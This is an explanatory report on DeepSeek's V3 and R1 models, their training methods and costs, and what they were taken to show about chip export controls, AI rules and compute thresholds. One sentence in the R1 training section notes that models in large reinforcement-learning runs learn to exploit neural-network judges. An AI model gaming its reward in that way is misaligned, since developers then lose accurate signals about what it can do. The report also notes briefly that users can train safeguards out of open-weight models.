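# What DeepSeek's 2025 models were taken to show about chip export controls, domestic AI rules and compute thresholds

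## What DeepSeek released, and which rules applied at the time

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, based in Hangzhou, that develops large language models and publishes them for anyone to use. It released a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, on January 20, 2025. Both came close to the best American models of the time at a stated training cost far below American budgets, even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Americans drew conflicting policy lessons from this. Some wanted tighter export controls on chips, while others concluded that the controls had failed. Some blamed domestic AI rules for holding American developers back, and some concluded that regulators could no longer identify dangerous models by the amount of computing that goes into them.

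### The company and V3

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2019 it ranked first among Chinese hedge funds, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Firms like this often run their own data centers and put great effort into making them faster, so High-Flyer already had engineers and hardware when it set up DeepSeek in 2023. By mid-2022, before any American controls on AI chips, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the world's most advanced AI chips. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many.

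DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on December 26 and reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. V3 uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of the network's specialized blocks, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of the compute used to train V3, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same run would have needed about 18 times as much compute if all 671 billion parameters had been active. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at about $5.6 million, excluding research, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

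Developers use AI chips both for training models and for inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers. They pay for training before the first user arrives, but the cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, and R1's answers are very long.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In September 2024, the American company OpenAI showed with its o1 model that a language model does much better at mathematics and programming if it learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its training method. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described how to train a model to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

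Training starts from V3's base model and a set of questions with checkable answers, such as math problems with a single numerical answer or coding tasks that a compiler can test. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a simple program checks whether each final answer is right and whether the reasoning sits between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as a judge at this stage because models in large training runs learn to exploit such judges.

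The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other 15. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. It caps the size of each update and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. An older method, PPO, normally needs an extra network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing.

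DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of this training, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. It limited each answer to 32,768 tokens at first and later to 65,536. Much of the computation in this kind of training is inference, because the model has to write an answer before a program can score it. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The answers grew longer as training went on, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

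That model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the V3 base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for sticking to one language. It then trained the model on selected good answers and ordinary writing tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

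*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in the version published in Nature in September 2025, gives the scores for each stage. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition, barely above R1-Zero. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. The mathematical ability therefore came almost entirely from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and the later stages turned the model into a product. R1 also depended on V3. Guo and colleagues argue that the potential for complex reasoning already lies in the pre-trained model, so anyone hoping to repeat R1 cheaply needs a strong base model first.

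DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, broadly agreed, writing that R1 matched or nearly matched o1 on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming, at a price to users 27 times lower. OpenAI had by then announced a stronger successor, o3, but had not released it, so o1 was still the best reasoning model that the public could use. R1 had caught up about four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

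### Open weights and distillation

DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights, or parameters, under the MIT License, which allows people to run the model, modify it and sell what they make with it. The company called R1 "fully open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact because it kept the training data back. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can train its safeguards away. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that risk. They rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when a separate filtering system is added, but someone running a private copy can leave that system out.

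DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek reported that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Some of the smaller ones run on a good laptop. Distillation takes little computing power because most of the work of finding out how to solve the problems was already done in training the larger model.

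Ball thought V3 had probably learned from OpenAI's outputs, since it often introduced itself as an OpenAI model. This is weak evidence on its own, because by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT text, and a model could have learned to do this from that text.

### The reaction

V3 had impressed specialists in December, but the wider public noticed DeepSeek only after R1 and the free chatbot app that ran on it came out. By January 25 the app had been downloaded 1.6 million times and ranked first in the iPhone stores of six countries, including the United States and Britain, Fortune (2025) reported. On January 26 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. The BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger* repeated the phrase. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589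 billion of market value. This was the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock-market history and more than twice the previous record, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. That evening Donald Trump, one week into his second term, told House Republicans in Miami that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also thought it was good news because he expected companies to reach the same results for less money, Quartz reported.

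Some early coverage confused R1 with V3. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, dated R1 to December and put its training cost at under $6 million, but both the month and the figure are V3's.

### The chip rules

The first American controls on AI chips, of October 7, 2022, set limits on a chip's total processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The ban applied only to chips that exceeded both limits. Officials knew this would stop sales of the A100 and its coming successor, the H100. CSIS learned from government sources that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and expected Nvidia to need years to design a better chip that complied with the rules.

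Nvidia needed far less time. Its chips contain electrical fuses for switching off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses in finished A100s, which lowered their interconnect speed but not their processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, took minor re-engineering. A slow interconnect matters when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can partly make up for it in software, and many of the techniques in V3 suit chips with this weakness.

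Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not close the gap until October 2023, when new limits barred exports of both the A800 and the H800. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's sales to China passed $9 billion, though that total includes chips with little use in AI. The new limits did not affect H800s already in Chinese data centers. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China for about a year.

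Nvidia then made another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. It has much less processing power than the H100 but fast memory, which makes it more useful for inference than for training. Nvidia was still legally selling it there when R1 was released.

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a framework known as the diffusion rule, which extended chip export controls from China and some other countries to the whole world. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a law firm's summary, describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions, and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule was partly meant to cut off gray-market routes into China. The Commerce Department's export-control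 bureau, BIS, explained that exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it. That put the compliance date at May 15, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before then, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule therefore can't have affected V3 or R1.

### The domestic rules

American developers faced little federal regulation specific to AI. The main instrument was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required companies working on the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behavior from a model (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, this applied to any model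 trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

Section 4.2 imposed a duty to report, but it did not require a license to train a model or permission to release one. By the estimate above, V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute that would have triggered the model-reporting duty, so an American company training the same model would not have had to file that report. The section also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

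Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day R1 came out. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and nothing suggests that DeepSeek influenced the decision. Trump said he revoked it because it hindered innovation and imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control", according to Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy*. In another order that week (Federal Register, 2025), he directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to draft a new AI action plan.

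States, meanwhile, were moving toward more regulation. In 2024 Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems. It was not due to take effect until 2026, and the governor who signed it had complained of its "complex compliance regime". Ball counted similar bills in at least a dozen states. A Texas version would have created a central AI regulator with power to make binding rules. Ball wrote that analysts expected as many as a thousand state AI bills in 2025 and that legislators had already introduced several hundred, though he considered many of them harmless. Almost none of these measures were in force when DeepSeek trained its models.

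The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. This provision was to apply from August 2025.

### What the readings disagree about

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what the training cost. Many companies and governments could have a model near the frontier if it took only a few million dollars, but fewer could if that sum covers just the last step of a far larger program. People also disagree about whether the chip controls work, which is hard to judge from a model trained on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Some dispute whether domestic rules slow American developers, since the chief federal rule was a reporting duty and the best-known state law had not yet taken effect. There is also disagreement about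 whether training compute tracks risk, because V3 fell below both the American and the European thresholds and within a month became the base of a model that rivaled o1.

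## How cheap DeepSeek's training was, and why

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is chip time multiplied by an assumed rental price. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s rather than renting, so the $2 stands in for the cost of owning the chips. That rate looks fair, since Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, assumed between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour when it estimated other companies' costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. That range would put V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

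Most of the training time went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The cluster took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion took just under two months. DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to Guo and colleagues' Nature paper. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips. DeepSeek also used some chip time to make training data.

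| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compares the new figure with those of American rivals, but the $294,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1. A developer starting from scratch would need the full $5.87 million and a good deal more.

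### Whether the numbers add up

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. Epoch AI tested this suspicion in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* by comparing the reported hours with the amount of arithmetic the model must have needed. Training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP already worked out for V3. Two of the six are used to process the token (one multiplication and one addition), and the other four are used to calculate how each parameter should change.

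An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. At that rate, DeepSeek's chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, and V3 needed only 23% of that. If DeepSeek had left out most of its hours, the chips would appear to have done more work than is possible in the time reported. They did rather little for that time, and Epoch AI concluded that the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

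The check depends on the number of tokens DeepSeek reported. As Dario Amodei pointed out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, anyone can verify the size of a published model, but not how much text it was trained on. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, but he accepted the $6 million figure. If DeepSeek had reported only half the real tokens and hours, the run would have cost about $11 million, which would hardly change the debate.

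R1's reported cost also looks plausible on a rough check. Before DeepSeek published it, Epoch AI had guessed that the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero cost about $1 million, assuming that the model generated 65,536 answers at each training step. DeepSeek later disclosed that the number was 512. Over the whole of training, the model generated roughly a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed, at about a fifth of the cost it had guessed. The chips must therefore have done far less arithmetic per hour than in pre-training. This is partly normal, because a chip generating long answers spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The reported hours are still ample for the training DeepSeek describes.

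### What the sum leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure excludes salaries, as well as earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It includes the cost of using the chips for the hours of the final run, but not the cost of buying them. Amodei's figures imply a price of about $20,000 per chip, so the 2,048 H800s would cost about $41 million to buy.

The figures also leave out some smaller items. DeepSeek prepared for R1 with a 30-billion-parameter trial model on older A100 chips, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, and the $294,000 does not include that work. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of post-training can hardly include training that model.

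DeepSeek has not published its research spending, but data from other companies suggests what share went to final training runs. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took up a minority of research computing at all of them. If DeepSeek is similar, its research computing over the period cost at least twice the headline figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The estimates differ mostly because they include different costs.

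The highest estimates assume that DeepSeek had a very large stock of chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the total at 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei repeated the number but warned that nobody could be certain of it. He had said in interviews that all 50,000 were H100s, but later corrected this because SemiAnalysis had reported a mix of the three. He valued the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many.

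Far fewer than 50,000 chips are documented. DeepSeek has described using 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1, which may be some of the same chips, and CSIS traced more than 10,000 A100s to its parent company. SemiAnalysis is the only source for the rest. Any H100s would matter most, because the United States never allowed their sale to China. The Decoder reported that American officials had suspected DeepSeek of having some. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect.

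If the estimate is right, the V3 run used a tiny part of DeepSeek's computing capacity. Fifty thousand chips supply 2.788 million chip-hours in 56 hours, or somewhat longer if many of them are the slower H20s. The $5.6 million is therefore a good estimate of what it costs to repeat the final run once the method is known, but a bad guide to what it costs to build a company that can develop such a method. Amodei objected for this reason to comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend. He argued that the billions pay for whole companies, and he thought DeepSeek's spending as a company was not vastly different.

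### How V3 saved computing

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 61 layers. In each one, a token passes through an attention block, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward block, which holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses all the parameters. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek divided the feed-forward block into 257 small networks, or experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches.

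By Epoch AI's count, the experts that the router chooses among hold 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses eight of every 256 experts, or about 20 billion parameters. Nearly all of the remaining 18 billion are always active, which brings the total to roughly 37 billion per token.

A dense model with 671 billion parameters ought to be better than V3, so the eighteenfold difference in arithmetic per token doesn't show how much the design saved compared with an equally good dense model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison. It is dense and needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per token as V3, yet V3's base model did better in DeepSeek's own tests.

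Many developers had stayed with dense models partly because, in a mixture-of-experts model, the router may keep choosing the same few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's routing score. After every training step, it lowered the number for experts that had been overused and raised it for those that had been underused. This number affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs receive.

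The experts are also on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between them. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the calculations. Epoch AI estimated that one of the several transfers in each layer could have taken more than 11 days in total over the training run if all of it had gone over the slowest links. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to at most four servers and wrote a schedule that moves one batch of data while the chips work on another. To make this possible, it set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for communication. The designers of the 2022 chip rules had not accounted for these software remedies for a slow interconnect.

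Eight-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. Developers had normally trained with 16-bit numbers. Halving the length in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations, and it also saves memory. However, eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so the standard practice is to scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits. A single extreme value then pushes all the others toward zero.

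DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group. The H800 also makes rounding errors when it adds up many eight-bit products, up to nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the router and the attention calculations, at higher precision throughout. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. DeepSeek presents V3 as the first demonstration of eight-bit training on an extremely large model.

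The compressed key-value cache mainly reduces how much V3 has to store while writing an answer, though it often appears in lists of reasons for the model's cheap training. Amodei praised it as one of DeepSeek's most innovative improvements. A model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, the "keys" and the "values". With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer (128 attention heads, each with 128 keys and 128 values). DeepSeek trained the model to compress these into 512 numbers and to reconstruct what it needs from them. Another 64 numbers record the token's position, for a total of 576, or 57 times fewer than ordinary attention would store.

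Pre-training does not need this cache, because the model processes whole passages at once. The compression helps when the model generates text, both in serving users and in the reinforcement learning behind R1, which required millions of long answers. It saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

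R1's low price to users is weaker evidence of efficiency than it seems. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap between R1's price and o1's to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's thin one.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Few of these ideas were new in December 2024. DeepSeek had already used the compressed cache and its version of mixture of experts in V2, released earlier that year. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations that went into the pre-training of V3 and Llama 3. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 he listed for V3, and he suspects that even this share is too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. The count doesn't measure how much each innovation saved, but it suggests that DeepSeek was mostly combining and extending methods that any well-read competitor could also use.

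Because costs were falling for everyone, V3 has to be compared with what an American company would have paid to train a similar model at the end of 2024. Amodei made the best-known comparison, though he had a stake in the result as a competitor and because his essay argued for stricter chip controls. He started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay. By his count, it was seven to ten months older than V3. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which made a model as good as Sonnet three to four times cheaper by the time he was writing. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two, meaning that Anthropic could have matched it for half of Sonnet's cost. If the yearly trend had made training four times cheaper, then on these estimates a model like V3 would have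 cost an eighth as much as Sonnet through normal progress.

Amodei wrote that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", without giving an exact number. V3, at $5.6 million, was on trend if it was eight times cheaper than Sonnet, which would put Sonnet's cost at about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper and fell short of the trend. Amodei therefore concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

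The calculation depends heavily on the factor of two, for which Amodei gave no measurement. He pointed to Sonnet's lead in real-world coding and in many evaluations, but DeepSeek's own benchmarks showed V3 at about the same level. If the two models were equal, the trend would predict a cost only three to four times lower than Sonnet's. V3 would then have been cheaper than the trend predicted as long as Sonnet cost more than about $22 million, which is quite possible if it cost "a few" tens of millions.

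Independent researchers have measured the fourfold rate, or something close to it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then needed to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, since the two usually grow together. They did this with families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, only compute can explain why a larger model does better. Their equation is

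C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's ability, F its training compute, k the gain from extra compute and b the quality of the methods. The families gave an average k of 0.168, and among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Plausible rates run from 1 to 50 times a year, depending on which family k comes from. Ho and colleagues got about nine, with a range of 3 to 40, for only the models with the most efficient methods. An older estimate, which Barnett cites, is about three. In Amodei's calculation, a full year at a rate of three makes V3's expected cost six times lower than Sonnet's, and a rate of six makes it twelve times lower. His figure of eight is between the two. V3 would be much cheaper than expected if the true rate were at the bottom of the full range, and much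 more expensive than expected if it were at the top.

The rates also measure slightly different things. Amodei's fourfold figure includes cheaper hardware and better engineering, while Ho and colleagues count only operations. Eight-bit arithmetic lowers the cost of a run but not the number of operations, so it helps V3 only when runs are compared by cost.

Comparisons of compute support Amodei's calculation. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 but did much worse on benchmarks, which Epoch AI attributed to its older methods. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency. In 2026 it estimated that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training o1 took ten times that, though it called the o1 figure speculative. These estimates suggest that DeepSeek was an excellent follower, close to the general pace of improvement and perhaps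 a little ahead of it, and none of them is consistent with a hundredfold breakthrough.

### How much distillation could explain

All of these comparisons credit DeepSeek with the capabilities of V3 and R1, but OpenAI has alleged since January 2025 that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses that accusation. The White House made a similar charge against Chinese developers in April 2026. The 2026 allegations do not by themselves show what went into a model that DeepSeek trained in 2024.

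DeepSeek has partly denied training on OpenAI's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up some of their knowledge this way. It adds that DeepSeek did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the closing phase of pre-training, but this denial does not cover the other phases. When the Nature paper came out, DeepSeek also said that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quoted one outside researcher who found this convincing and another who could not be completely sure.

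The denial is plausible for R1's reasoning. OpenAI showed o1's users the final answers but hid the model's chain of reasoning, so there was little to copy. R1-Zero also learned from questions with checkable answers, and DeepSeek has published the method in detail. The denial is more doubtful for V3, because the outputs of ordinary chatbots were what it would have needed to copy.

Distillation can save a lot of computing. Epoch AI examined smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On a test of graduate-level science, they reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute, and on a mathematics test at least a hundred times as much. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough, or about 0.03% of the text in V3's pre-training. The gains are smaller across a wide range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation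 among other methods, beat comparable models with a sixth of the tokens, and Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on distillation's broad gains. Overall, Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold.

A saving of that size would reduce how much of V3's efficiency can be attributed to DeepSeek's methods, although the training would still have taken 2.788 million chip-hours. If outputs from American models doubled what V3 got out of its training, DeepSeek's own engineering would account for only a fourfold saving out of Amodei's eightfold, which would put the company well behind the trend. American companies would then have paid part of the cost of V3 when they trained the models it learned from.

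## The case for tighter chip controls

If DeepSeek was roughly on the trend of falling costs, its low training cost does not show that chips have stopped mattering. In the weeks after R1's release, Amodei and several policy analysts in Washington went further, arguing that the United States now had more reason to keep advanced chips out of China.

### Why cheaper training can mean more chips

Amodei's essay, posted on January 29, 2025, starts from the observation that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company with $100 million could build the 60% model and keep $50 million, or spend the whole sum on a model that would have cost $200 million before. On the same scale, that model would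 solve about 66% of the tasks.

Amodei expects companies to spend the whole sum, because a smarter system is worth so much to them that only their finances limit the budget. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the same point with an analogy, arguing that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same gas, oil reserves would have become more valuable. The spending plans that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced after R1 came out fit this view. They came to hundreds of billions of dollars for 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024, according to CSIS. Budgets of that size take more than a few weeks to plan, though, so they are better evidence that R1 did not reduce demand for chips than that it increased demand.

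R1 cost so little partly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was still new. Amodei thought that spending $1 million on this stage of training instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He expected this period to end quickly as companies raised their spending on the stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

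Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips. He did not expect China's own chips to be competitive any time soon, so he thought China could get millions of good ones only if the United States sold them or failed to stop smugglers. He therefore considered well-enforced export controls the most important factor in whether China would have such AI too.

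Amodei called the two outcomes "bipolar" and "unipolar". In the bipolar world, both the United States and China have these systems. He doubted this balance would last, because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and already has a large industrial base. In the unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have them, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become lasting, since AI systems can eventually help build better ones.

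Amodei argues that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips do not refute the case for tighter controls, because officials never designed the controls to stop purchases that small. He says a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. At the price his figures imply, a million chips would cost about $20 billion.

He also wanted to ban the H20, Nvidia's inference chip for China. In February he told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that the H20 can't have produced V3 but may have helped with R1. As developers move more of their computing to inference, a rule aimed at training chips covers less of it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, adds that in December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which inference chips need. Chinese companies could still get that memory by buying H20s.

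Amodei also wanted a lead for safety reasons. He told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that time making its own systems safe. He agreed with a common objection to AI safety laws, that China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down. Chip controls ease this dilemma because they widen the American lead without requiring developers to hurry.

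### The argument from delay

Lin and Heim's argument began with the Commerce Department's year-long delay in barring the H800, though by their account the department had realized its mistake after about a month. If it had acted sooner, DeepSeek might have had to train V3 on H20s, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. At that ratio, training V3 would have taken about 18.7 million chip-hours instead of 2.788 million, or just over a year instead of about two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

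The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver, and that Nvidia had only begun shipping its Blackwell generation when R1 appeared. The legal limit stays fixed while American companies buy better chips every few years and Chinese stockpiles age. On this view, January 2025 was too early to judge the 2023 rule, and V3 is evidence only about the 2022 rule, which had loopholes.

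This explains well how DeepSeek got its chips, but it does not establish that a faster rule would have prevented V3. High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100s before there were any controls, and Nvidia rates each of them at about 3.1 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they could in theory have done V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about a month. SemiAnalysis also credited DeepSeek with 30,000 H20s, which could have supplied 18.7 million chip-hours in 26 days. Both calculations ignore slow connections between the chips and the other work the chips had to do. A faster rule would probably have made training V3, and the experiments behind it, slower and more expensive. Lin and Heim claim only that DeepSeek would have faced "greater difficulty".

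Supporters of controls risk blaming every Chinese success on whichever loophole officials closed last. The Foundation for American Innovation avoided this by predicting that the American lead in hardware would become clear and grow as the new chips spread. Ball wrote more cautiously that the gap between the two countries' best models could widen again.

Supporters also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which CSIS attributed to using H800s instead of H100s. If so, even the flawed first rule put Chinese companies at a disadvantage.

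The controls may also help American developers directly, but only while chips are scarce. Nvidia could sell every chip its manufacturer could make, so a chip that did not go to China went to another customer, usually an American one. CSIS concluded that lifting the controls would have hurt the United States and helped China.

### Limiting how widely China can use AI

Ball defended the controls on January 28, but he thought they were always unlikely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a given benchmark score. One reason was that the algorithm behind R1 is knowledge, and he argued that "discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". Another was that a company can distill a stronger model for much less than that model cost to develop.

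Export controls could deny China "an AI computing ecosystem". A country gains productivity and military strength mainly by running a good model for millions of people, and Ball expected o1's successors to need far more inference than o1 did. Two countries could have equally good models while one of them used its model much less.

DeepSeek's service problems in its first weeks of fame gave some support to the case for tighter chip controls. The service had widespread outages, and the company stopped accepting new users for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considered a shortage of computing capacity far more likely. OpenAI was serving 400 million people a week at the time. The evidence is circumstantial, since any small company might struggle with a sudden rush of users.

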